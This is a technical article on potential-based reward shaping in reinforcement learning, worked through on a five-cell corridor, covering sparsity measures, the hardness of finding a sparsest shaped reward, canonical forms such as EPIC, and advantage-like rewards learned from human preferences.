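# Whether the sparsest reward among potential-shaping equivalents is the intended one

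## Reward functions and potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts on an environment and sees the result. The designer specifies the agent's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. In potential-based shaping, the designer also assigns a number, the potential, to every situation the agent can be in, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step. This can speed up learning without changing the best course of action. But every reward function has infinitely many shaped versions with the same best behavior, so an observer who sees only the behavior cannot tell which version the designer intended. One proposal is to pick the sparsest version, the one that is zero on the most steps. It is hard to judge whether that version is the intended one without exact definitions, so those come first.

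### States, values and a corridor

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every state that may come next. A single step, from state s by action a to state s′, is a transition, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each one. Later rewards normally count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it, so that a run through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on has the return

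G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A policy that maximizes this expected sum is optimal.

The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 4 is the goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. In each of the other four cells, the agent can move left or right. Moving left from cell 0 hits a wall and leaves the agent in place. All eight transitions are deterministic. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other transition gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

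The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected return the agent can get from state s. In cell 3 the goal is one move away, so V* is 1. Each extra cell of distance multiplies V* by 0.9, so it is 0.9 in cell 2, 0.81 in cell 1 and 0.729 in cell 0. Q*(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Moving left from cell 3 gives no reward and puts the agent in cell 2, where V* is 0.9. Discounting that value by one step gives a Q* of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the move.

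The difference between the two is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It measures how much return a single bad move loses. Moving left from cell 3 has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, while moving right has an advantage of zero, as every optimal action does. A task may have many optimal policies, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) points out that it has only one V*, one Q* and one A*.

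### Adding a potential

An agent that starts by moving at random gets no feedback in the corridor until it reaches cell 4. This hardly matters in a corridor of five cells, but in a large task it can make learning impractically slow, so designers may want to add extra rewards. Rewarding progress toward the goal is the obvious choice, but it can produce the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

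The same problem arises in the corridor if the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every move to the right. An agent in cell 3 can enter the goal for a return of 1.5. Moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever gives a return of about 2.37, so the best policy is now never to enter the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of hint that avoids this. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is zero at terminal states. This is the potential. Then replace R by

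R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a state with higher potential and a penalty when it moves to one with lower potential. In the corridor, let Φ equal the cell number for cells 0 to 3 and zero at the goal.

| Transition | R | R′ | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0, left (wall) | 0 | 0 | −0.0729 |
| Cell 0, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 1, left | 0 | −1 | −0.1539 |
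| Cell 1, right | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cell 2, left | 0 | −1.1 | −0.171 |
| Cell 2, right | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cell 3, left | 0 | −1.2 | −0.19 |
| Cell 3, right (goal) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Under R′, an agent in cell 3 still does best to enter the goal, even though that move now has a reward of −2, the lowest of any move. Entering immediately gives a total of −2. Stepping back once and then returning to enter the goal gives −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2 = −2.19, and staying away forever gives −3.

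The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over a whole run, the shaping terms contribute

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s1), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s1). The same happens with s2, s3 and every later state. After T steps only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0).

If the run ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as it always is with finitely many states. Either way, shaping adds only −Φ(s0) to the return. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

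Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that single steps around a loop may well carry positive bonuses, so it is too strong to say that a loop earns no shaping reward. The cancellation rules out only a net gain from looping relative to the original task. An agent that shuttles forever between cells 2 and 3 gains 0.7 on every move to the right and loses 1.2 on every move back. If it starts in cell 2, its discounted return is exactly −2, which is −Φ(2) plus the zero it would have earned without shaping.

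This argument works from any starting state, so shaping lowers both the value of a state and the Q-value of each action there by Φ(s). Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Because the same Φ(s) is subtracted from V* and Q*, it cancels in their difference, and the last column of the table is the same for R, R′ and every other shaped version. If the designer uses V* itself as the potential, the shaped values are zero everywhere and the reward becomes advantage-like. Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change of reward shifts the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same constant only if the change is potential shaping.

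A shaping class is the set of all rewards that shaping can turn into one another at a fixed discount factor. The corridor's class has four free parameters, the potentials of cells 0 to 3.

### The theorem and its converse

Ng and colleagues proved a result in two directions. The first is that if the added term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaped and original tasks have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities. This follows from the cancellation above.

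The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the converse: if the added term does not have that form, there exist some transition probabilities and some original reward for which no optimal policy of the altered task is optimal in the original one. The term may still do no harm in a particular task. For example, a designer might penalize the agent by 0.1 for bumping into the corridor's wall. No potential produces that penalty and nothing else, yet the agent still walks right, as before. But if the original reward had been 0.05 for each bump and nothing for anything else, the best policy would have been to stand at the wall and push, and the penalty would make it better to avoid bumping.

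In its 1999 form, the converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics and must allow for a jump from any state to any other. Real designers know more. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe this partial knowledge as a graph of the possible transitions. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, they prove that potential shaping is still the only safe additive change if the graph has what they call distinguishing actions. This means that whenever two different states can follow a state s, there are two different actions, one of which may lead to the first state and the other to the second.

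The corridor passes this test with only its eight transitions and a resting place at the goal, because left and right always lead to different cells. So even when the corridor's layout is known and only the reward is uncertain, no other additive term is safe for every reward.

### Terminal states and undiscounted tasks

The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies assumes that the potential is zero at terminal states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which the guarantee fails without this condition. From some state, one action leads to a goal worth 0 and another to a goal worth 100. Let the first goal have a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10 and the starting state a potential of zero. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, the agent chooses the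 goal worth 0. This happens because the shaped return contains a leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the run ends and therefore on what the agent did.

With discounting, shaping can change the optimal policy even when there is only one goal, because the leftover potential term also depends on when the run ends. If the corridor's goal has a potential of −2 and every other cell has a potential of zero, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the agent does better to stay out forever.

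Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where a run ends, even if the agent merely ran out of time. Skalse and colleagues define a potential as being zero at terminal states. They treat a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and that gives no further reward. For γ below 1, this already requires the potential Φ to be zero there, because shaping would otherwise add a nonzero reward of (γ − 1)Φ at every step spent in that state.

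The other condition concerns tasks without discounting. When γ is 1, γᵀ no longer shrinks, so a run that never ends keeps its leftover term. For this case the theorem has an extra premise, which Klassen states as a property of the transition probabilities, that the agent reaches the absorbing end state with probability 1 from any state and under any policy. The corridor does not satisfy this premise, because an agent that always moves left never reaches the goal. Suppose cell 0 has a potential of 5 and the other cells have zero. With γ = 1, an agent in cell 1 can step left, collect 5 and stay there forever without losing any reward, whereas walking to the goal earns 1. The shaped task therefore has a different optimal policy from the original, even though the potential at the goal is zero.

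### Rescaling and redistribution

A designer can also multiply every reward by the same positive constant without harm, a change Ng and colleagues describe as familiar from utility theory. Rescaling is not a kind of shaping. Suppose the reward at the corridor's goal were 2 instead of 1. A potential that produced this change would have to leave the reward for bumping into the wall at zero, which forces Φ(0) = 0. The moves to the right then force Φ to be zero in cells 1, 2 and 3 in turn, so the potential can add nothing at the goal. Rescaling also multiplies A*, which shaping leaves unchanged. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) leaves rescaled rewards out of the class because its pictures of rewards work at any scale. Rescaling does not affect sparsity measured by a count, since a positive factor never turns a zero into a nonzero reward or the reverse.

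Skalse and colleagues define another change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the states that may follow an action while keeping the average the same. It has no effect in the corridor as it stands, because each action has only one possible result. On a slippery floor, a move right from cell 3 might reach the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent in cell 3. The original reward gives 1 for reaching the goal, an average of 0.8 per attempt. A reward that gives 4 for slipping and 0 for reaching the goal has the same average, and therefore the same Q-values and optimal policies.

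If the floor is dry, the agent still receives 1 at the goal under the original reward, but it receives nothing under the redistributed one because it never slips. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result: wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, redistribution under the old ones can give an action any average reward under the new ones. Jenner and Gleave define their equivalence class by shaping because two rewards in the same shaping class stay equivalent in an environment with different dynamics.

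In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). More changes are possible if only the optimal policies must stay the same. In the corridor, a reward of −1 for every move to the left and zero for every move to the right also sends the agent to the goal, but it lies outside the shaping class because its advantages differ from the original's.

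### Which reward was meant?

An observer who sees only behavior therefore cannot identify the reward, and watching an imperfect agent helps little. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that makes random mistakes, which become exponentially rarer as the expected reward they lose increases. Its choices depend on the reward only through A*, so even unlimited observation determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. Some other kinds of evidence would reveal more. If a person compared short fragments of behavior, and their errors followed the assumed pattern exactly, unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of every possible transition. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

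Without such data, the corridor's four numbers remain undetermined. The reward that gives 1 at the goal and the reward that gives −2 there are in the same class and have the same optimal policies. Most people would find the first far easier to read. Jenner and Gleave suggest this is because a reader of a sparse reward can attend to the few transitions where it is not zero. The first reward is zero on seven of the eight transitions, and the second is zero on only one. But being easier to read doesn't make a reward the one the designer intended, and the optimal policies can't identify that reward because they are the same for every member of the class.

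## What "sparsest" means and how a sparsest reward is found

Rewards in the same shaping class have the same optimal policies but assign zero reward to different transitions, so sparsity can distinguish between them. Which one is sparsest depends on how one measures sparsity and over which transitions.

### Three measures

Take a list of transitions and give each transition t a positive weight w(t). There are three common ways to measure how far a reward is from being zero on the whole list:

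- Count sparsity (L0) is the total weight of the transitions with nonzero reward. If every weight is 1, this is simply their number.
- Total-size sparsity (L1) is the sum of w(t)|R(t)|.
- Squared size (L2) is the sum of w(t)R(t)².

These measures can rank rewards differently. In the corridor, with every weight equal to 1, the designer's reward has a count of 1 and a total size of 1. The advantage-like reward has a count of 4, but its four penalties are so small that its total size is only 0.588.

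Which reward is sparsest depends on the list of transitions as much as on the measure of sparsity. If the list contains only the moves of an expert who walks from cell 0 to the goal, the advantage-like reward is zero on all of them, while the designer's reward still has a count of 1. This reverses the earlier ranking by count. Jenner and Gleave weight every possible transition equally in their gridworlds, but they use a sample in a continuous control task, where the transitions can't all be listed.

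Weights can also reverse a ranking. An agent that starts in cell 0 and moves at random makes an average of four moves in each direction from cell 0, three from cell 1, two from cell 2 and one from cell 3 before the episode ends. With these averages as weights, the designer's reward still has a total size of 1, but the advantage-like reward now has 1.285. Equal weights are not neutral either, because in a continuous space what counts as "equal" depends on the coordinates that describe the states. Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit in their formulas for this reason.

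Jenner and Gleave minimize either |R| or log(1 + |R|) rather than the count itself, because the count has no useful gradient and a learned reward usually contains noise that no potential can turn into exact zeros. The logarithm is closer to a count because it grows slowly for large rewards, but it makes the ranking depend on the scale of the reward. In the corridor, when the goal is worth 1, the logarithmic objective is lower for the advantage-like reward (0.545) than for the designer's reward (0.693). When the goal is worth 10, it is lower for the designer's reward (2.40) than for the advantage-like reward (3.54).

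### The zero-reward equation

A shaped reward is R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It is zero exactly when

Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′).

Each transition gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the potentials of the nonterminal states. A potential function that satisfies a transition's equation makes that transition's reward zero, so the sparsest representative by count comes from the potential function that satisfies the most equations.

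With discounting, some potential Φ always satisfies at least one equation per nonterminal state. To construct it, we choose one possible transition out of each nonterminal state and define Φ(s) as the discounted return from following these transitions from s. That return is the reward of the first step plus γ times the return from the next state, so all the chosen equations hold. A task with m transitions and n nonterminal states therefore always has a representative with at most m − n nonzero rewards.

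In the corridor, this bound is 8 − 4 = 4. Choosing "right" in every cell makes Φ equal to V* and gives the advantage-like reward, which has exactly four nonzero values. Choosing "left" in every cell makes Φ zero, because an agent that only moves left never collects anything. This gives the designer's reward, for which three of the four remaining equations also happen to hold.

### What shaping cannot remove

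Without discounting (γ = 1), shaping cannot change the total reward of a cycle, because the cycle ends in the state where it began and the potentials left over at its two ends cancel. If that total is not zero, every reward function in the class must give a nonzero reward to at least one transition in the cycle. Cycles with nonzero totals that share no transitions must each contain their own nonzero reward, so the number of such cycles is a lower bound on the number of transitions with nonzero reward.

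For example, suppose every step in the corridor, including the last, has a reward of −1. Bumping into the wall is a cycle with a total reward of −1. Going back and forth between cells 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3 gives a total of −2. These four cycles share no transitions, so every member of the class has at least four nonzero rewards.

If each cell's potential is minus its distance from the goal, exactly four rewards are nonzero. Every move right has a reward of 0, every move left has −2, and hitting the wall has −1. Potentials of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in cells 0 to 3 also leave four nonzero rewards, but now every move left between cells has a reward of 0 and every move right except the last has −2. Eight members of this class tie for the fewest nonzero rewards, so "the sparsest reward" may not be a single reward.

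Without discounting, a set of transitions can all have zero reward at once exactly when the rewards around every loop made of those transitions sum to zero. In these sums, a transition followed backward contributes minus its reward, and all terminal states count as one. This follows from a theorem by Tibor Gallai, which *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems* (Bérczi, Göke and colleagues, 2022) uses. The theorem concerns inequalities of the form Φ(u) ≤ Φ(v) + w, one for each arrow from u to v in a network, and says that they can all hold together exactly when no cycle of arrows has a negative total w. Requiring a transition to have zero reward gives an equation, which is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, one for each direction of travel, so the total around a loop can be neither negative nor positive.

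Discounting changes this. Take a cycle of k steps that starts and ends at s, and let C be its discounted reward. If all its transitions are to have zero reward, substituting each equation into the one before it gives

Φ(s) = C + γᵏΦ(s), and so Φ(s) = C / (1 − γᵏ).

With discounting, every reward on a cycle can be made zero even if their total is nonzero, but this fixes the potential of every state on the cycle. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, making the reward for hitting the wall zero requires a potential of −1/0.1 = −10. Each two-step cycle requires −1.9/0.19, which is also −10. A potential of −10 in cells 0 to 3 therefore gives all seven transitions before the goal a reward of zero, and the last step a reward of −1 + 10 = 9. This leaves one nonzero reward, compared with at least four without discounting. At γ = 0.99, that one reward is 99.

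Two cycles conflict when they share a state but give it different potentials. Suppose the designer gives a reward of −1 for hitting the wall and 0 for moving between cells. Hitting the wall gives cell 0 a potential of −10, while going back and forth between cells 0 and 1 gives it a potential of 0. At least one transition in these two cycles must therefore have a nonzero reward.

Paths that never return to their starting point can also force some rewards to be nonzero. Jenner and colleagues call a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. Suppose an agent in a grid is rewarded for passing a coin, which it does by going right and then up, but not by going up and then right. The two returns differ, so at least one of the four transitions has a nonzero reward in every member of the class.

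### Why the count is hard to minimize

Standard methods such as Gaussian elimination quickly determine whether a set of linear equations has a solution, but if it has none, they do not find the fewest equations to drop so that the rest have one. *Almost Consistent Systems of Linear Equations* (Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for equations with at most two unknowns each, which include the zero-reward equations.

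The problem of finding a sparsest reward includes Multiway Cut, the task of removing as few links as possible from a network so that no path connects any two of its marked nodes. Multiway Cut is NP-hard with three or more marked nodes, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

A similar construction turns any such network into a reward:

1. Make every node a state. For every link, add a state with two actions that lead to the two ends of the link for a reward of zero. Both transitions can keep a zero reward only if the two ends have the same potential. Otherwise one of them becomes nonzero.
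2. Number the marked nodes from 1 to q. Give marked node i more exit actions than the network has links, each of which ends the episode with a reward of i. Any potential other than i would make all these exits nonzero, which is worse than cutting every link.
3. Give every unmarked node q exits, with rewards from 1 to q. A potential can make at most one of these zero, and all q values do equally well.

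The potential with the lowest count thus gives every node a number from 1 to q, and the links whose ends have different numbers form a smallest cut. Minimizing the count is therefore NP-hard at any discount factor above zero, even in deterministic tasks that always end within two steps.

Finding the sparsest reward is less difficult when that reward is nonzero on only a few transitions. For equations over a field such as the rational numbers, Dabrowski and colleagues give an exact algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the number of equations that fail but only polynomially with the size of the system. For rewards, each equation that fails corresponds to a transition with nonzero reward, so even a large task can be manageable if there are few such transitions.

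An approximate answer may also be hard to find. Bérczi and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the fewest failures for rational equations with any number of unknowns. *Optimal FPT-Approximability for Modular Linear Equations* (Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same hardness for equations with two unknowns, modulo any whole number from 2 up, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of that conjecture by one of its models in October 2026. But potentials are ordinary numbers rather than remainders, so the modular result does not settle how closely one can approximate the sparsest reward.

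### Minimizing total size

Minimizing the total size is much easier. Introduce a number u(t) for each transition and minimize the sum of w(t)u(t) subject to

−u(t) ≤ R(t) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ≤ u(t).

At the minimum, each u(t) equals the absolute value of the shaped reward. The objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. For the corridor, the program has four potentials, eight values of u and sixteen inequalities.

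The solution tends to make some rewards exactly zero. The total size is a piecewise linear function of the potentials, its slope changes only where some reward is zero, and it has a minimum at a point where several rewards are zero at once. With discounting, at least one minimum has as many zero rewards as there are nonterminal states. In the corridor, the minimum is the advantage-like reward, which has exactly four zeros. The linear program therefore does not return the designer's reward there, even though that reward has the fewest nonzero values.

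### When L1 recovers a sparse reward

There is a simple condition under which the linear program does return a given sparse reward. Let S be the support of the reward R, meaning the set of transitions where it is not zero. For any potential, write D(t) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the shaping term. Suppose that every shaping term that is not zero everywhere has less absolute mass on S than off it:

Σ over S of w(t)|D(t)| < Σ outside S of w(t)|D(t)|.

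Then R is the only member of its class with the smallest total size.

To prove this, take any other member, R + D. On S, the absolute value of R + D is at least |R| − |D|. Outside S, R is zero, so the absolute value is |D|. Adding these up shows that the total size of R + D is at least

(total size of R) − (mass of D on S) + (mass of D outside S),

and by assumption this is more than the total size of R.

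The condition is also necessary for recovering every reward that is zero outside S. Suppose some D has at least as much mass on S as outside it, and let the reward be −D on S and zero elsewhere. Adding D to this reward gives zero on S and D outside S, so the new reward has no more mass than the original. The original is then not the only minimum, and may not be a minimum at all.

In the corridor, S contains only the step into the goal. With Φ = V*, the shaping term is −1 on that step and has a total mass of 0.588 elsewhere, so the condition fails. Shaping replaces one large reward with several small penalties whose total magnitude is smaller.

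A longer corridor has room for more of these penalties. With n cells before the goal and equal weights, a shaping term with mass 1 on the last step has a mass of at least 1 + γ − 2γⁿ elsewhere. This bound exceeds 1 exactly when γⁿ⁻¹, the optimal value of the cell farthest from the goal, is below one half. L1 therefore recovers the goal reward once there are 8 cells before the goal at γ = 0.9, or 70 at γ = 0.99. With the weights of the randomly moving agent, four cells are enough, because the mass elsewhere is at least 1.285.

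### Unique representatives that need not be sparse

Several other rules pick one reward from each class without looking for zeros. One is to minimize the squared size. Raising Φ(s) slightly lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount and raises the reward of every transition into s by γ times as much. At the minimum, these changes must balance:

Σ over transitions out of s of w(t)R′(t) = γ × Σ over transitions into s of w(t)R′(t).

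Jenner and colleagues define the divergence of the reward at s as the difference between the two sides, divided by a weight for the state. They prove that each class has exactly one member whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that this member has the smallest L2 norm. If the potential has to be zero at terminal states, the member with the smallest norm has zero divergence at all the other states.

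With equal weights, the corridor's divergence-free version is nonzero on every transition. It gives about 0.063 for entering the goal and penalties between 0.064 and 0.120 for the other seven transitions. Squaring counts one large reward more heavily than many small ones, so the rule favors spreading reward out. Its advantage is stability, since the divergence-free versions of two rewards are never farther apart, in L2 distance, than the rewards themselves.

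EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure the distance between rewards, removes shaping by averaging. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its canonical form as

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states with the same distribution. If one shapes R, the second term cancels the added γΦ(s′), the third cancels −Φ(s) and the averages of Φ that remain cancel one another.

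These averages include jumps that the agent cannot make. Suppose entering the corridor's goal from any other cell is worth 1, even by an impossible jump, and all five cells are equally likely. The canonical reward is then 0.656 for the real step into the goal and −0.164 for each of the other seven transitions. Each step spent resting at the goal earns −0.144, so the canonical reward would not be equivalent to the original reward in a task that ends there.

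Impossible jumps are a practical problem when the rewards come from data. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They tested EPIC on randomly shaped versions of one reward in a task with eight states. The canonical value was the same each time when the sample included every transition, but it had a standard deviation of 7.36 when about 77% of the transitions were missing.

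Their own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, averages mainly over states that follow the sampled transitions and adds four more average rewards to cancel the potentials that would otherwise remain. "Sparsity" in the name refers to how few transitions are in the sample, not to how many rewards are zero.

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer a reward from behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward in each state, using the action form of a reward, R(s, a), which averages over the possible next states. The paper assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-term value. The logarithm of that probability is then a reward that explains the behavior, so an ordinary classifier that predicts actions already supplies one member of the class.

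To choose another member, the researcher specifies a distribution μ over the actions in each state s and a number g(s), and requires the average reward in s under μ to equal g(s). The paper proves that exactly one reward in the class meets this condition, and finds that reward by solving one linear equation for the long-term values of actions under μ.

This rule does not always produce a sparse reward. If μ gives all actions equal weight and g is zero, a nonzero reward for one action requires a reward of the opposite sign for another action in the same state. If μ puts all its weight on one action, such as doing nothing, that action has a reward of zero everywhere, and the choice of action determines the other rewards. In the corridor's class, setting the reward for moving left to zero gives the designer's reward, while setting the reward for moving right to zero gives the advantage-like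 one.

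## Rewards shaped by the value function

The advantage-like reward, which gives zero for every move to the right in the corridor, comes from using the optimal value function V* as the potential. Designers sometimes choose this potential because it makes learning easy. But common methods for learning from human preferences can produce the same reward, or a similar one, without anyone choosing it.

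### From potential to advantage

With V* in place of Φ, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

If an action can lead to several states, take the average over s′. The first two terms then average to the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and acts optimally afterward, which is Q*(s, a). The last term does not depend on s′. The average shaped reward is therefore

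Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

V*(s) is the largest Q-value available in s, so this average is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

Therefore, no policy has an expected return above zero. A policy that always takes an optimal action gets exactly zero, so the new optimal value is zero in every state. The new Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times zero, which is A*(s, a). An agent that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward is therefore acting optimally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) proves this and shows that the discount factor used in training no longer matters, since it only multiplies zero.

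In the corridor, every move to the right gives zero reward. For example, moving right from cell 2 gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and entering the goal gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Hitting the wall or moving left gives the negative A* values from the corridor table, which range from −0.0729 at the wall to −0.19 in cell 3. These values penalize delay. A move to the left wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so it loses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the cell's value. Hitting the wall wastes one step and loses 10%. Because no positive reward marks the goal any more, a reader would have to work out its location from the penalties.

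Without discounting, the argument holds only if every policy eventually reaches the end. If γ is 1, V* is 1 in all four cells of the corridor, and shaping by it makes all eight rewards zero, including the one for entering the goal. An agent that stays away from the goal forever then gets the same total reward as one that walks straight to it.

When the result of a move is uncertain, averaging over outcomes affects the count of nonzero rewards. On the slippery floor from earlier, a move right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.8, and V* in cell 3 is about 0.976. The shaped reward is about 0.024 for reaching the goal and −0.098 for slipping. Weighted by probability, these average to zero, so the move has zero reward in action form but adds two nonzero rewards to the count in transition form.

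Ng and colleagues recommended V* as a potential because it leaves little to learn. Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. Shaping by V* is therefore like starting every action in a state at V*(s), which is already correct for the optimal actions, so learning only has to lower the others. But a designer who knows V* has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

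### Zero on optimal actions, but not sparse

In a deterministic task, an agent that acts optimally always receives an advantage-like reward of zero. Every suboptimal action, however, has a nonzero reward. If each state has k actions and only one is optimal, the reward is nonzero on (k − 1)/k of all possible transitions, which is half in the corridor and three quarters in a grid with four directions.

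*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of reward in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent can move in four directions, so there are 196 state-action pairs. The original reward is nonzero for only one of them, moving right from the goal cell, which gives 10 and ends the episode. A different action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. Shaping this reward with V* made it dense, with rewards spread over most of the grid.

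The sparsity measure is the number of states in which at least one action has a nonzero reward. Under the advantage-like reward, a state is excluded from this count only if all its actions are equally good. The original reward has a count of one.

The dense reward was much better for learning. Devidze and colleagues call a reward informative if optimal actions beat the others by a clear margin even when the agent looks only a few steps ahead. They prove that the version shaped by V* achieves the highest possible score on this measure. Sparsity, which they use as a stand-in for how easily a person can interpret a reward, conflicts with informativeness.

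Their own method compromises by allowing nonzero rewards in only a limited number of states, such as five, in addition to the goal, and making the reward as informative as it can within that limit. In the four rooms, an agent trained on the result learned quickly. A reward the researchers designed by hand, with +1 for optimal actions and −1 for others in five states, led to suboptimal behavior. But their method guarantees only that a policy optimal under the new reward was also optimal under the old one, so the new reward may lie outside the shaping class.

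### Shaping by any policy's value function

Every policy π has a value function V^π(s), the expected return from s when the agent follows π. Using it as the potential gives an average reward of

Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a),

the advantage of taking action a once over following π from the start. It is positive if a is better than what π would do and negative if it is worse.

When π and the environment are both deterministic, π selects one transition out of each state, and V^π is the return from following those transitions. This is the potential that solved the previous section's zero-reward equations, one per state, so the shaped reward is exactly zero on every action π takes.

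For the policy that always moves left in the corridor, this potential is zero, so shaping leaves the plain goal reward unchanged. The goal reward is therefore also an advantage function, and its 1 for entering the goal is the advantage of entering over never arriving. The same formula gives the designer's reward when applied to a policy that always fails and the advantage-like reward when applied to one that always succeeds.

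Other policies give other members of the class:

| Policy used for the potential | Nonzero rewards in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Always left | 1 for entering the goal |
| Left in cells 0 and 1, right in cells 2 and 3 | 0.81 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, −0.9 for moving back, −0.19 for moving left from cell 3 |
| Always right | The four penalties for hitting the wall or moving left |
| Left or right with equal probability | All eight, from ±0.027 in cell 0 to ±0.288 in cell 3 |

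The last policy is random, so only the average of its rewards in each cell is zero.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If an agent follows a policy π and receives the advantages of another policy μ as its reward, its expected total reward is the return of π minus the return of μ. The return of μ doesn't depend on π, so the best policy stays the same. They also show that using an approximate advantage function makes the learned policy worse by only a limited amount, provided the data used to learn the function cover the states and actions the agent will encounter.

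Q-values do not have this property. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the best policy under a Q-value reward falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the largest possible return. The corridor shows how this can happen. If Q* is the reward, entering the goal from cell 3 gives 1 and ends the episode. Moving left gives 0.81 and moving right again from cell 2 gives 0.9, so an agent that goes back and forth forever is rewarded repeatedly for being near the goal and gets a discounted return of about 8.5. Subtracting the value of the current state removes this incentive.

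### Preferences that reflect regret

Researchers often learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behavior. They look for a function g of single steps that satisfies

P(first clip preferred) = logistic(sum of g over the first clip − sum of g over the second).

The logistic function turns a difference into a probability, with a difference of zero giving one half. Most methods assume that g is the reward, and therefore that people prefer the clip with the larger total, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. In 2022 they had argued that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and so prefer the clip with less regret, which is the sum of −A* over its steps.

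One clip shows an agent walking from cell 0 to cell 2, and another shows an agent walking from cell 2 to cell 0. Both have a partial return of zero under the designer's reward, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer each clip equally often. The first clip has no regret and the second has a regret of about 0.325, so the regret model predicts that people will favor the first.

If people judge by regret, the function that explains their choices is A*. The fitting procedure is the same whether people are assumed to judge by regret or by total reward, so a researcher who assumes total reward will still obtain an approximation of A* and call it the reward, even without choosing V* as a potential.

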